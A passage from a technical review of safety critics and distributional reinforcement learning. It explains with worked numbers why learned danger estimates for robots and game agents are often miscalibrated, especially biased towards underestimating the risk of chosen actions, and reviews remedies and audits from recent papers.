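V = P(event) × E[γ^T | event],

and they train a second network to predict the last factor from episodes in which the event happened. On FrozenLake, a small grid game with slippery ice, they compared the result with the true probability. The corrected estimates were much closer than the uncorrected ones.

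However, the event they predict is success, defined as reaching a goal without entering an unsafe region. Discounting lowers the estimated probability of success, so the error is on the cautious side. If the event were a fall, discounting would make the robot look safer than it is. The correction would also be harder to learn for falls, because the second network could train only on episodes that ended in a fall.

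Another approach is to replace the discounted sum with a fixed period. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) trains a critic to predict, at each moment of a simulated four-legged robot's run, whether the run will continue without a failure for the next H steps. The critic's output is its estimate of the probability of staying safe for H steps, and every training target is an observed outcome. Ju, Peters and Arenz found that a longer period catches more slow-building failures but makes the critic harder to train, and sometimes too cautious in unfamiliar conditions.

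Other parts of their training also shift this probability. Failures are rare, so Ju and colleagues fill each training batch with a fixed proportion of unsafe moments. This inflates the output just as extra weight on failures does. If 1% of moments are unsafe but they make up half of each batch, a moment with a true risk of 1% gets an output of 50%. They write that replaying failures helps maintain calibration, but without a correction its likely benefit is fewer missed failures. They also give less weight to failures further ahead, which lowers the output and brings back a kind of discounting. Finally, they average the most pessimistic members of a group of critics. The result may be a good alarm, but it no longer estimates the H-step probability.

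Some developers treat the output as a score from the start. *SEVI* (2026), a method for training robot arms, sets a separate risk limit for each task from 50 successful and 50 failed runs. The limits were 0.44 for plucking blocks, 0.61 for carrying a nut and 0.65 for inserting a USB plug. Nobody would knowingly accept a 65% chance of failure at each step, but the limits worked as cut-offs on a score. Moving both these limits and a second limit on uncertainty by 20% changed the success rate by less than 9% in every task.

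### Safety margins

Other critics learn how far the robot can stay from danger. In Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, an engineer chooses a margin, such as the robot's distance in metres from the top stair. The margin becomes negative once the robot is over the edge. The value of a situation is the smallest margin the robot will have from then on if it steers as well as possible. A value of 0.5 means the robot can always stay at least half a metre from the stair.

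A *control barrier function* b is also positive in safe situations and negative in unsafe ones. The controller may choose only actions that satisfy

(rate of change of b) + α(b) ≥ 0,

where α(b) is zero at the boundary and grows with b. Far from the stairs the robot may approach quickly, but it has to slow down as it gets closer. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, use functions of this kind to guarantee that a robot can always get back to a region known to be safe.

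If α(b) is proportional to b, multiplying the barrier score b by ten doesn't change which actions are permitted, so the size of the score is partly a matter of convention. A probability can't be rescaled this way. Reachability values have fixed units, but they are in metres. The usual versions assume that the robot moves exactly as its model predicts, so a wet floor could make random slips more likely without changing the value. Converting a margin into a number between 0 and 1 doesn't make it a probability of failure unless someone fits the conversion to observed failures.

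Barrier functions for systems with random disturbances give a lower bound on the probability of staying safe, which *EigenSafe* (Jang, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes as often too conservative. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) also aims for a guarantee. It defines safety as the probability that the system stays safe at every one of K steps, puts error bounds on a learned model of the system's motion, and checks every state the system could reach within those bounds. The guarantee has a clear meaning over a fixed period, but a robot guaranteed at least a 95% chance of staying safe may actually have a 99.9% chance.

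### A survival rate instead of a discount

Jang and colleagues want a critic tied directly to the probability of survival. Removing the discount isn't enough, because almost every robot eventually fails over an endless run. The probability of surviving forever is then zero in every situation, so it can't distinguish one situation from another. They look instead at how quickly the probability of survival declines.

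Let Z(t, s) be the probability that a robot starting in situation s has not fallen after t steps. To survive t + 1 steps, it has to survive the first and then t more, so

Z(t + 1, s) = E[Z(t, s′)],

where Z is zero after a fall. Jang and colleagues treat this as an *operator* T, a rule that turns one function of the situation into another. If there are only a few situations, T is a table of the probabilities of moving between the safe ones. The chance of falling is missing from the table, so some rows add up to less than 1, and each application of T loses a little probability.

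An *eigenfunction* φ is a function that T rescales without changing its shape: Tφ = λφ. The factor λ is its *eigenvalue*. After many steps only the eigenfunction with the largest eigenvalue still matters, and

Z(t, s) ≈ C φ(s) λ^t,

with C a constant. The dominant eigenvalue λ is the long-run chance of surviving one more step, and φ(s) shows how safe each situation is compared with the others. For a single rate to apply everywhere, the robot must be able to get from any safe situation to any other without falling first.

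For example, suppose a robot is either in a corridor, where it never falls, or at the top of the stairs, where it has a 10% chance of falling on each step. After every step it survives, it has a 10% chance of being at the stairs next. Its chance of falling on each step after the first, if it has survived so far, is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so λ = 0.99. The probability of surviving t steps is 0.99^(t−1) if the robot starts in the corridor and 0.9 × 0.99^(t−1) if it starts at the stairs. If φ is 1 in the corridor, it is therefore 0.9 at the stairs.

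The robot's chance of surviving 100 steps is 33% from the stairs and 37% from the corridor, so the 0.9 is not its chance of completing a long delivery. To calculate these percentages, we need λ, t and C as well as φ. Jang and colleagues train networks to learn λ and φ, with the largest value of φ fixed near 1, but their training doesn't estimate C. Long-run predictions are also very sensitive to λ. A robot's chance of surviving 1,000 steps is 90% if λ = 0.9999 but 37% if λ = 0.999.

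Their experiments test whether the critic leads to safer behaviour. In four simulated tasks, such as landing a spacecraft or walking while keeping a ball on a plate, their method balanced reward and survival better than three other methods. They attribute this to a more accurate assessment of safety. That may be right, but the comparison doesn't measure accuracy, and a better ranking of actions could have produced the same result.

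They also had a robot arm pour almonds into a pan. At each moment the arm's policy proposed 50 actions, and the critic ranked them by φ. Higher-ranked actions generally led to fewer spills and collisions, and in one run φ dropped when the grip was insecure, before the almonds spilled. But the top-ranked action did worse than expected from this trend, and the arm performed best when it took the tenth-ranked action. Jang and colleagues suggest that the highest-scoring actions tend to be unlike those in the training data.

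These results support φ as a ranking, except at the very top. Testing calibration would require predicting the share of runs that survive for a given time, then counting how many do. The arm made only 20 attempts at each setting, so even with no failures, the true failure rate could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. The theory connects λ and φ to survival probabilities, but the experiments don't show that the learned values match those probabilities.

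### A critic describes one policy

In the almond experiment, the critic learned from 353 recorded attempts, 203 of which ended in a spill or collision. Its λ and φ describe the behaviour in those recordings, but the arm behaved differently in use because the critic was choosing its actions.

The same problem affects any critic trained with the Bellman equation, because the next action, a′, comes from a particular policy. Suppose a robot near the stairs has a 5% chance of falling under its ordinary policy, but only 0.1% when a safety filter blocks its worst actions. A critic that is accurate for the ordinary policy gives an estimate 50 times too high for the filtered one.

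This is why Srinivasan and colleagues collect their critic's training data with the filter on. But when they compute the targets, they draw a′ from the unfiltered policy, because the critic overestimates the risk of failure early in training and would otherwise reject most safe actions. A critic that fitted those targets perfectly would output the discounted failure probability of the robot without its filter.

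Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) make use of such a mismatch in *MESA*. Their critic first learns from recordings that consist largely of failures, so it initially overestimates the danger to a more careful robot. They consider this desirable because it prevents accidents while the robot learns a new task, and they expect the overestimate to fade as the critic trains on the new policy. Until then, the output overstates the probability of failure by an amount that depends on how badly the recorded robots behaved. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) builds in an overestimate on purpose.

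Ju and colleagues keep the filter on throughout training so that the policy learns under the conditions in which it will later run. This narrows the gap, but every change to the policy or the filter still changes the probability that the critic is supposed to predict.

### Failures that the critic prevents

A safety critic's predictions are harder to check than weather forecasts because acting on them often prevents the predicted failure, whereas a forecast doesn't affect the weather. If the critic gives a step a 30% chance of a fall and the robot therefore turns back, nobody learns whether it would have fallen.

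Suppose the critic blocks 1,000 actions that it rates as having a 30% chance of causing a fall, and this estimate is correct. A backup policy takes over each time and falls in 1% of cases. The log then contains 10 falls where the critic predicted 300, so a tester who scores the forecasts against the log will conclude that the critic overstates the danger thirtyfold. If the tester leaves out the blocked actions, they can check the critic's calibration only below the blocking threshold, and can't tell whether the actions rated at 30% are that dangerous.

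Underestimates of the probability of failure are discovered more often than overestimates, because a robot that acts on them eventually falls. When an estimate is too high, the robot stops, and the log looks the same as if the warning had been justified. The robot can therefore avoid a safe route indefinitely without producing any evidence that the route is safe.

One remedy is to let a small random sample of the blocked actions through. If the robot carries out 5% of those 1,000 actions, the tester gets 50 outcomes and should expect about 15 falls. That is enough to distinguish a 30% risk from a 3% risk, but repairing a real robot after that many falls on a staircase would be expensive.

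Software makes it easier to check a critic's estimate after the system has intervened. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) studies language models that carry out tasks step by step while a critic estimates whether they will fail. In one arrangement, an estimate above 0.6 makes the system undo the last action and let the agent try again. The original attempt then has no outcome to compare with the estimate. But if a tester can restore the state, they can repeatedly run copies of the agent from the undone action in a sandbox and count how often they fail.

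## In which direction do learned danger estimates err, and why?

A robot that consults a safety critic before each step tends to take actions with a low estimated risk. Even if the critic overestimates risk as often as it underestimates it, its estimates for the actions the robot takes will be too low on average, because the robot is more likely to take an action when the critic underestimates its risk.

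### Choosing the lowest estimate

Suppose the robot has five possible actions, each with a true 10% risk of a fall. The critic rates each one with an independent, normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The lowest of five draws from a standard normal distribution averages −1.16, so the lowest estimate averages

10% − 1.16 × 5% = 4.2%.

The action the robot takes therefore looks less than half as dangerous as it is. The estimate for that action is too high only if all five estimates are too high, which happens 3% of the time. The estimates for the four rejected actions average about 11.5%, so those actions look slightly more dangerous than they are.

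With two actions, the lowest estimate averages 7.2%, and with ten it averages 2.3%. Shared errors weaken the effect. If the critic misjudges all five actions by the same amount, choosing the lowest estimate adds no bias. If the errors have a correlation of 0.75, the underestimate halves to 2.9 points. Neural networks tend to make similar errors about similar actions, so the real effect is probably smaller than it would be if the errors were independent.

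The direction of the bias doesn't depend on the normal distribution. Let Q(a) be the true risk of action a, and let ε(a) be an error that averages zero. Then

E[min over a of (Q(a) + ε(a))] ≤ min over a of Q(a),

because the lowest estimate can never exceed the estimate for the action that is truly safest, and that estimate is right on average.

Choosing the action with the lowest estimate still helps if the true risks differ. Suppose they vary around 10% with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and the critic's errors are as before. The lowest estimate then averages 1.8%, and that action's true risk averages 5.9%. The chosen action is safer than most, but its true risk is over three times the estimate.

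A calibrated critic would avoid this bias. In this example, it would move every estimate halfway towards 10%, and the lowest estimate would then average 5.9%, which is correct. But the critic has to be calibrated given all the estimates that the robot compares. A calibration test that pools actions from many situations doesn't establish that.

Applying a fixed limit to estimated risk also favors underestimates. Suppose a robot takes the fastest route with an estimated risk below 5%. Ten fast routes each have a true risk of 15%, and one slow route is safe. If the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, each fast route has only a 2.3% chance of falling below the limit. But there is a 21% chance that at least one does, in which case the robot takes a route with three times the permitted risk.

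### How training spreads the error

Bootstrapping passes the shortfall back to earlier steps. In Q-learning, a common training method, the target for each step includes the lowest danger estimate among the actions available at the next step. Suppose all the danger lies in the last step, where every action has a true risk of 10%, and each estimate has an error of 1 point. The lowest of five estimates at the last step averages 8.8%, which becomes the target for the step before. The estimates at that step have new errors, so the lowest averages 7.7%. By the fifth step from the end, the average has fallen to 4.2%, the same as for a single choice with 5-point errors.

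The policy tends to avoid actions with high estimated costs, so overestimates enter fewer training targets and spread less than underestimates (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025, *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*).

Many methods train a separate policy network instead of comparing every action. They have the same bias, because training pushes the policy towards actions with lower estimated danger. These methods often use a penalty weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, which rises while the estimated danger is above a limit and falls while it is below. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that even a small error can put the estimate on the wrong side of the limit and move the weight in the wrong direction. Underestimating danger therefore makes particular actions look safe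 and can also weaken the penalty on dangerous actions in general.

### Measured underestimates

Wu and colleagues tested SAC-Lagrangian, a method that reuses experience collected by earlier policies. They ran the current policy for 100 episodes and compared the average discounted cost with the critic's estimate. On both example tasks, the critic severely underestimated the cost, and the policy often exceeded its limit. They expected large errors because the stored experience doesn't match what the current policy does.

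Reused data can't be the only cause of this bias, because Gao and colleagues also found it in two methods that learn from fresh experience, CPO (constrained policy optimization) and PID-Lagrangian. During training on several tasks, the critics' estimates were consistently and significantly lower than the average cost measured over 1,000 episodes of the current policy.

These experiments measured discounted totals of penalties, such as those for entering a hazard zone or breaking a speed limit, not the probability of a single disaster. Their comparisons also measure only average bias, so they don't show whether low estimates are further from the truth than high ones, which a calibration test would show.

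Slow learning could cause underestimates, as could the selection effect. If unsafe events are rare, a new critic may need a long time to learn that a situation is dangerous. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, found underestimates early in training on navigation tasks and attributed them to sparse cost signals. They concluded that on such tasks this bias limits safety more than the agent's way of exploring does.

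None of these experiments separates the effect of slow learning from the effect of selection. A tester could do so by comparing the critic's error on actions the robot chooses with its error on random actions in the same situations. Slow learning should make the danger estimates too low for both kinds of action, while selection should mainly affect the estimates for chosen actions.

### Combining several critics

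A simple remedy is to train two critics and use the higher estimate. In the first example, where each of five actions has a true risk of 10%, this would raise the chosen action's average estimate from 4.2% to about 8.1% if the two critics' errors were independent. Gao and colleagues tried the method, adapted from an algorithm called TD3, on two navigation tasks. It reduced the underestimate but did not eliminate it. They attribute the remaining bias to errors that the two networks share, although the example shows that some bias can remain even when the errors are independent.

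Wu and colleagues use an ensemble, a group of critics that train on the same data from different starting weights. They replace the single estimate with an upper confidence bound,

average of the estimates + k × their standard deviation.

The direction of the error depends on k. If five critics with independent 5-point errors rated the five actions, the lowest bound would average about 9% with k = 0.5 and about 14% with k = 2. But if all five made the same errors, they would agree perfectly, so the bound would add nothing and the average would again be 4.2%. Critics trained on the same data are likely to share some errors, so their disagreement can understate how wrong they are.

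The bound adds most where the critics' estimates differ most, usually because data are scarce. It can therefore make an unfamiliar safe action look riskier than a familiar dangerous one. Wu and colleagues found that the bound improved safety, but warned that it can also rule out good policies. They therefore added a penalty term that keeps the policy from swinging across the limit. The new data then come from similar policies, so the critics' estimates differ less and the overestimate shrinks. On two tasks, adding the penalty made costs and rewards much steadier than using the bound alone.

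Li and colleagues' method, COX-Q, has each critic predict a set of possible costs instead of an average. It pools and sorts the predictions, discards the lowest few and averages the rest. If the discarded predictions are all zero, discarding a fifth of the pool raises the average by a quarter. For example, eight zeros and two tens average 2, and discarding two of the zeros raises the average to 2.5. But if every prediction is zero, the estimate stays at zero, so the method can't detect a danger that none of the critics predicts.

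Li and colleagues measured the bias of COX-Q on navigation tasks and found that it approached zero during training, while the methods they compared it with were unstable or too cautious. However, they had switched off the discarding step for these tasks, because costs were so rare that discarding could slow learning. They credit the improvement to pooling the predictions.

They did use the discarding step in simulated driving, with 2,000 test drives in each of three scenarios. The table compares COX-Q with CAL, the full method of Wu and colleagues. Unsafe events in training include leaving the road.

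| Scenario | Test collisions, CAL | Test collisions, COX-Q | Unsafe events in training, CAL | Unsafe events in training, COX-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 186 | 99 | 1,544 | 1,665 |
| Intersection | 23 | 12 | 739 | 1,123 |
| T-junction | 36 | 21 | 1,675 | 1,794 |

COX-Q had fewer collisions in testing but more unsafe events in training. Li and colleagues trained each method only once per scenario, so some of the difference may be luck. The methods also explore differently, which makes it hard to say how much the cost estimates contributed. Even with COX-Q, the car collided in 5% of the overtaking tests.

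### Overestimating on purpose

Selection makes estimates too low, so developers can try to start with estimates that are too high. Adding the same amount to every estimate does not work well, because it leaves the order of the actions unchanged. When Gao and colleagues added a constant of 3, 5 or 15 to the cost estimate, the agent earned less reward and exceeded its limit more often with 5 than with 3.

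The critic in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* targets the selected actions. An extra term in its training raises the output for actions that the current policy would choose, and lowers it for actions in the stored data. Before each step, the robot draws up to 100 candidate actions from its policy and takes the one with the lowest output. It also checks that output against a limit,

ε = (1 − γ)(χ − v),

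where χ is the failure probability that the designers tolerate per episode and v is the failure rate in the previous round of training. With γ = 0.99, χ = 3% and v = 1%, ε is only 0.02%. If v exceeds 3%, the limit becomes negative and no probability can meet it. The robot then takes the lowest-rated candidate anyway, so at that point only the order of the estimates matters.

On five simulated robot tasks, such as walking without falling, this method had up to 50% fewer catastrophic failures in training than earlier methods, with similar or better rewards. Failures still occurred when χ was zero, mainly because the critic was inaccurate early in training. The average failure rate fell below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes. In theory, a larger overestimate gives a better guarantee against failure, but if it is too large, no action passes and the robot stops. The cap of 100 candidates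 prevents this, but it breaks the guarantee early in training.

In *Safe But Not Sorry*, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2025) argue that such critics raise their estimates almost everywhere. The policy then can't distinguish real hazards from places that are safe but unfamiliar, and when the penalty for danger is high, nearly every action looks unsafe. Their Uncertain Safety Critic concentrates the overestimate where its estimates are uncertain, as measured by how sensitive its parameters are to a given example. It doubles the extra weight when the predicted danger is above average.

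The table gives the average reward and cost per episode on five simulated tasks. The standard critic has no deliberate overestimate.

| Task and cost limit | Standard critic: reward, cost | Conservative critic: reward, cost | Uncertain Safety Critic: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal2, 5 | 7.54, 5.65 | 8.65, 5.28 | 8.84, 5.05 |
| CarButton1, 5 | 5.12, 5.96 | 5.48, 5.57 | 6.38, 6.02 |
| CarButton2, 5 | 2.48, 4.04 | 6.45, 6.49 | 7.69, 6.32 |
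| FetchReach, 5 | 1.98, 3.18 | −1.53, 3.91 | 3.92, 3.20 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.1 | 3.19, 0.32 | 4.13, 2.71 | 3.76, 0.20 |

The Uncertain Safety Critic usually balances reward and cost better, but it still exceeds the limit in four of these tasks. Bethell and colleagues claim about 40% fewer safety violations. In their example, CarButton1, they compare it with an agent that has no safety mechanism and a cost of 9.50. The conservative critic had a lower cost on that task than the Uncertain Safety Critic did.

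These results only partly support the complaint about conservative critics. In ten test runs on CarButton2, where a car must reach the right button among hazards, the agent with the conservative critic succeeded in 80%. The agent with the standard critic, which does not deliberately overestimate danger, never succeeded and had a cost of zero, so it behaved more timidly. The Uncertain Safety Critic's agent succeeded every time, but its average cost was 13.6, nearly three times the limit.

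Bethell and colleagues also compared maps of estimated and true cost in CarGoal2, measuring how well each estimated map captured the change in cost from place to place. The error was 0.10 for their critic, 0.58 for the standard one and 1.95 for the conservative one. This supports their claim that the conservative critic blurs the edges of hazards. But adding the same amount to every point on a map leaves this error unchanged, so a map can score perfectly while overstating every cost. They call their uncertainty scores well calibrated because larger scores tend to go with larger errors, but this shows only that the scores rank the errors well.

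### Correcting towards observed costs

Gao and colleagues use observed costs to decide how much to raise the estimate. Their method, MICE, stores unsafe states that the previous policy reached and adds a penalty in situations that resemble them. It finds the ten nearest stored states, gives each a similarity of

0.001 / (d² + 0.001),

where d is its distance from the current state, and takes the square root of the sum. If all ten are at a distance of 0.1, the penalty is 0.95 before rescaling. At a distance of 1, it is 0.1.

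A weight β controls how much of this penalty enters the critic's training target. β rises when the critic's estimate is below the discounted costs in recent runs and falls when it is above them. In the experiments, MICE's bias approached zero, and its estimates were closer to the true costs than those of the method that takes the higher of two estimates. On four tasks with speed limits, MICE kept costs within the limit throughout training and learned about as fast as the other methods or faster.

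Of the remedies here, this one comes closest to calibration because it can correct errors in either direction. But it corrects average costs, and it needs recent runs in which costs occurred. If a robot falls once in 10,000 deliveries, a few hundred recent deliveries will probably contain no falls, so β drops even if the critic's risk estimate is already too low.

The formula also multiplies β by γⁿ at the nth update, so the penalty eventually disappears even if the critic still underestimates the danger. Gao and colleagues' proof that the estimates converge to the true costs relies on this fading. It also assumes that there are finitely many situations and that the robot visits each one infinitely often.

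### Situations that an opponent chooses

So far, the robot has chosen among actions in whatever situation came up, but an opponent, such as a driver trying to provoke a crash, can search for the situations in which the critic is most wrong. If the critic's errors are independent across situations and have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the worst underimate among 10,000 situations averages 19 points, enough to make a 20% risk look like 1%.

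Such a situation might come up once in 10,000 ordinary deliveries, too rarely to affect a calibration test, but it could come up every time when an opponent is trying to make the robot fall. The critic can therefore be well calibrated for ordinary deliveries and badly wrong against the opponent.

The remedies above offer limited protection. A memory of unsafe states helps only near those the robot has already encountered. An ensemble raises its estimate only where its critics disagree, so an opponent would look for situations in which they all make the same mistake. Testers can search for such situations and add them to the training data, but the retrained critic will have errors elsewhere, and the testers would have to search again.

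## Do learned return distributions show where the real risk lies?

A safety critic summarizes the possible outcomes of an action in one number. Distributional reinforcement learning instead trains a network to predict the whole distribution of returns. A designer could use that distribution to estimate the chance of a fall or to find situations where one action is riskier than another. Whether either use is justified depends on how the network represents and learns the distribution.

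### From an average to a distribution

Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the usual Bellman equation, which relates average returns, with

Z(s, a) =ᴰ R + γ Z(s′, a′).

Z(s, a) is the random return after action a in situation s, R is the reward for the current step, and the D means that both sides have the same distribution. As with a safety critic, the training target for each step includes the network's own prediction for the next step. If that prediction is a 98% chance of +10 for a delivery and a 2% chance of −1,000 for a fall, and the current reward is 0, then with γ = 0.99 the target is a 98% chance of 9.9 and a 2% chance of −990.

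Discounting lowers the probability that a safety critic reports, but in a return distribution it leaves the 2% probability unchanged and shrinks the loss. A fall 300 steps away appears at −1,000 × 0.99^300 ≈ −49, so a designer who looks only near −1,000 will miss it.

A network can't output an arbitrary distribution, so each method uses an approximation. Bellemare and colleagues' method, C51, uses 51 fixed, evenly spaced returns called atoms, and the network outputs a probability for each. For Atari video games, they spaced the atoms 0.4 apart, from −10 to 10.

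*Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017) introduced QR-DQN, which gives each of N returns a fixed probability of 1/N and trains a network to predict their values. These returns are *quantiles*; the 1% quantile, for example, is the return that 1% of outcomes fall below. During training, an outcome below the current estimate of the 1% quantile lowers it 99 times as much as an outcome above raises it, so the estimate settles where 1% of outcomes fall below it. *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018) introduced IQN, a network that takes a quantile level, such as 1%, as an input and can output the return at any level. It trains on levels drawn at random between 0 and 1.

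A common summary of the bad end of a distribution is *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average of the worst share α of outcomes. For the robot with a 2% chance of falling, the CVaR at α = 10% is

(2% × −1,000 + 8% × 10) / 10% = −192.

A robot that lost 192 on one delivery in ten would have the same CVaR, although its bad outcomes would be five times as common and much milder. CVaR combines likelihood with severity, so even a perfect CVaR estimate doesn't give the probability of failure.

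### How rare a disaster can the distribution show?

QR-DQN divides the probability into N equal slices and estimates a quantile at the middle of each. With 51 quantiles, the lowest is at level 1/(2 × 51) = 0.98% and the next is at 2.94%. Suppose the robot falls on 0.1% of deliveries, with a return of −1,000, and gets +10 on the rest. A perfectly trained QR-DQN puts all 51 quantiles at +10, so its estimate shows no risk of falling. The true CVaR at 1% is −91, but the network's is +10. If the chance of a fall is anywhere between 0.98% and 2.94%, one quantile moves to −1,000, and the designer reads a risk of about 2%. Showing a 0.1% risk takes at least 500 quantiles, and showing a risk of 1 in 10,000 takes 5,000.

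*Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Rowland, Dadashi and colleagues, 2019) proves the same point with a rare reward instead of a disaster. When the reward has probability 1/(4K), all K quantiles stay at zero, and the algorithm then chooses a worse action.

They also show that bootstrapping adds error of its own, because the quantiles at the next step don't contain enough information to determine the quantiles at this one. The average error across quantiles does shrink as their number grows. If R is the largest possible reward on one step, the error is at most

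2R(5 − 2γ) / ((1 − γ)² K).

For γ = 0.99 and K = 51, this bound is about 1,184R. Since returns can only lie between −100R and 100R, it rules nothing out at these settings. The error of an individual quantile is also not guaranteed to approach zero as the number of quantiles grows. Rowland and colleagues add that the learned distributions are often accurate in practice, so their accuracy has to be measured by experiment rather than inferred from the proofs.

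An estimated extreme quantile can also be an outcome that never happens. *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* (2023) describes a problem where the return is always below 20. With two quantiles, the method puts half the probability on 20. With 100 quantiles, the fit is very close, but one quantile is still at 20. If these returns were losses, the worst quantile would be a loss that can't occur.

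An implicit quantile network (IQN) has no lowest quantile level, but only one in a thousand of the levels sampled during training is below 0.1%. The network also still needs examples of the disaster in its training data.

C51 can assign any probability to an atom, even 0.1%, but its atoms cover a fixed range. If they run from −10 to 10, a loss of 1,000 is recorded as a loss of 10. If the designer widens the range to run from −1,000 to 10, the atoms are 20.2 apart, and C51 must represent any return between two atoms by splitting its probability across both. A guaranteed delivery 100 steps away has a discounted return of 3.66, but a perfectly trained C51 represents it as a 69% chance of +10 and a 31% chance of −10.2, which looks like a serious risk of a loss. Rowland and colleagues found that C51 overestimates the variance of returns because of this splitting.

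A learned return distribution may be accurate on average but wrong in the tail. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) bounds the error in CVaR, the mean of the worst fraction α of returns, by δ/√α, where δ is the root-mean-square error over all quantiles. The bound is about 3δ at α = 10% and 32δ at α = 0.1%. *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (2023) tries to compensate for the shortage of extreme data by fitting a generalized Pareto distribution to the tail. That could help when losses grow gradually worse, but a sudden return of −1,000 can't be predicted from earlier returns of +10.

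### Restarting the game 2,000 times

*When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?* (Prasad, 2026) compares learned return distributions with actual outcomes. Prasad trained 33 agents with QR-DQN, C51 and IQN on Breakout, Seaquest and Asterix from MinAtar, a set of miniature Atari games. The games run in a simulator, so he could save the exact state of a game and restart from it as often as he liked.

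He looked for states where the network predicted a trade-off between the two actions with the highest average return. His measure is the *excess Wasserstein gap*. Sort the quantiles of both actions, take the average absolute difference between matching quantiles, and subtract the difference between the two averages:

excess gap = average of |θᵢ(a₁) − θᵢ(a₂)| − |mean(a₁) − mean(a₂)|.

If one route always earns 7 and another always earns 5, the quantiles differ by 2 and so do the averages, so the gap between these differences is 0. If one route always earns 5 and another earns 0 or 10 with equal chance, the quantiles differ by 5 but the averages are equal, so the gap is 5. A gap of zero means one action is at least as good at every quantile, so cautious and bold agents can agree on it, while a positive gap means the choice depends on the agent's attitude to risk.

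For each agent, Prasad collected 2,000 states, ranked them by predicted gap, and audited 49 from across the ranking, including 14 from the top 2%. At each audited state he ran 2,000 continuations per action, each time restoring the saved game, forcing the action, and letting the agent play until the game ended or 1,000 steps had passed.

He counted a predicted trade-off as refuted if it was larger than the 97.5th percentile of the gaps he got by resampling the continuations. He counted a trade-off as confirmed if the gap in the continuations was larger than chance would produce. To measure what chance would produce, he split the continuations of a single action in half and compared the halves. Both tests correct for the large number of states. Many predictions are neither refuted nor confirmed, and a small one can hardly be refuted.

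| Algorithm | Top 2% refuted, Breakout | Top 2% refuted, Seaquest | Top 2% refuted, Asterix | States confirmed | Correlation with true gap, by game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN | 84% | 84% | 66% | 0 of 735 | −0.04 to 0.02 |
| C51 | 81% | 95% | 57% | 0 of 441 | −0.11 to 0.05 |
| IQN | 64% | 79% | 40% | 0 of 441 | −0.11 to 0.08 |

The clearest failures were Breakout states where the agent had already lost the ball. All 2,000 continuations gave the same return, so no risk remained. But the network's distributions for the two actions were wide and crossed, with gaps of up to 0.44. A fifth of the top Breakout states for QR-DQN were of this kind.

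Prasad also shuffled each agent's predicted gaps at random among its audited states and repeated the test. For QR-DQN, the test refuted on average 81% of the largest shuffled predictions, compared with 79% of the largest original ones. The networks therefore matched their largest predictions to states no better than chance.

This comparison is weaker evidence against the networks than it seems. Prasad concludes that these games contain almost no trade-offs of the size the networks predict. If the true gap is close to zero nearly everywhere, any large prediction is wrong, and even a skilful network's predictions would have little to correlate with. A network that never predicted any trade-off would have passed. The audit is therefore strong evidence of false alarms, but it can't show whether the networks would miss real risks.

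### Two wrong audits and a control

Prasad's first two attempts gave convincing but wrong answers, with errors in opposite directions. In the first, copying the game also copied its random-number generator, so every continuation replayed the same future. The supposedly true distributions therefore shrank to single points, which made all predicted risk look false. He noticed only because a game that should have placed objects at random had stopped doing so. Giving each copy a new random seed fixes the problem.

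The second attempt used 200 continuations and a fixed threshold of 0.05. At a high-variance Breakout state, two samples of that size from the same distribution differed by about 0.07 on average, and by more than about 0.22 in 5% of cases. The audit marked two thirds of the trade-offs as confirmed, but all of these were noise. The final version therefore compares each state with its own noise level and uses ten times as many continuations.

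Because the audit had confirmed nothing, Prasad tested whether it could detect real trade-offs in a ten-step corridor called RiskyGrid. At each step, the agent chooses between a certain 0.5 and a gamble that pays 0.5 plus or minus g on a fair coin. The agent can see g, which ranges from 0 to 2. The audit confirmed 143 of 147 trade-offs (97%), and the other four were states with g = 0, where there was no real trade-off to confirm. The correlation between predicted and true gaps was 0.92. In a version with smaller values of g, down to 0.05, the audit still confirmed at least 96% of the real trade-offs.

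So the audit works, and QR-DQN can learn real risk when that risk is easy to observe. Even here, the network ranked the gaps correctly but underestimated their size, so its discrimination was good but its calibration was imperfect. The gamble was also a coin toss, which is very different from a rare disaster because both outcomes occur often.

### Acting on the predicted risk

An inaccurate return distribution might still lead to good choices. Among the states with the largest predicted gaps, Prasad took those where one action clearly had the better true CVaR at 10%, and measured how often the network's CVaR picked that action. In Breakout, QR-DQN's CVaR picked it 81% of the time, compared with 44% for its average return. In Seaquest, CVaR picked it 34% of the time and the average 63%, and in Asterix the two did about equally well. IQN's CVaR did better than its average in Breakout and worse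 in Asterix. C51's CVaR did worse than its average in all three games.

Each percentage for QR-DQN and C51 comes from between 14 and 35 states, so the exact figures don't mean much. Even so, the 44% is odd. If a game has no real trade-offs, the action with the better average is also safer, so choosing by an accurate average should nearly always succeed. The learned averages were probably wrong about these close comparisons too. Prasad found no way to tell in advance whether a network's CVaR would help or harm.

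### Why the false risks appear, and what reduces them

Training seems to produce the false trade-offs. In Breakout they were as common after 500,000 steps as after 3 million, although the agents' scores rose from 8.6 to 14.4. Agents that differed only in random seed rarely shared them. When one agent predicted a large gap, the others typically predicted one about 4% as large at the same state. Ranking states by predicted gap therefore puts the biggest errors at the top, through the same selection effect that makes a robot's chosen actions look too safe.

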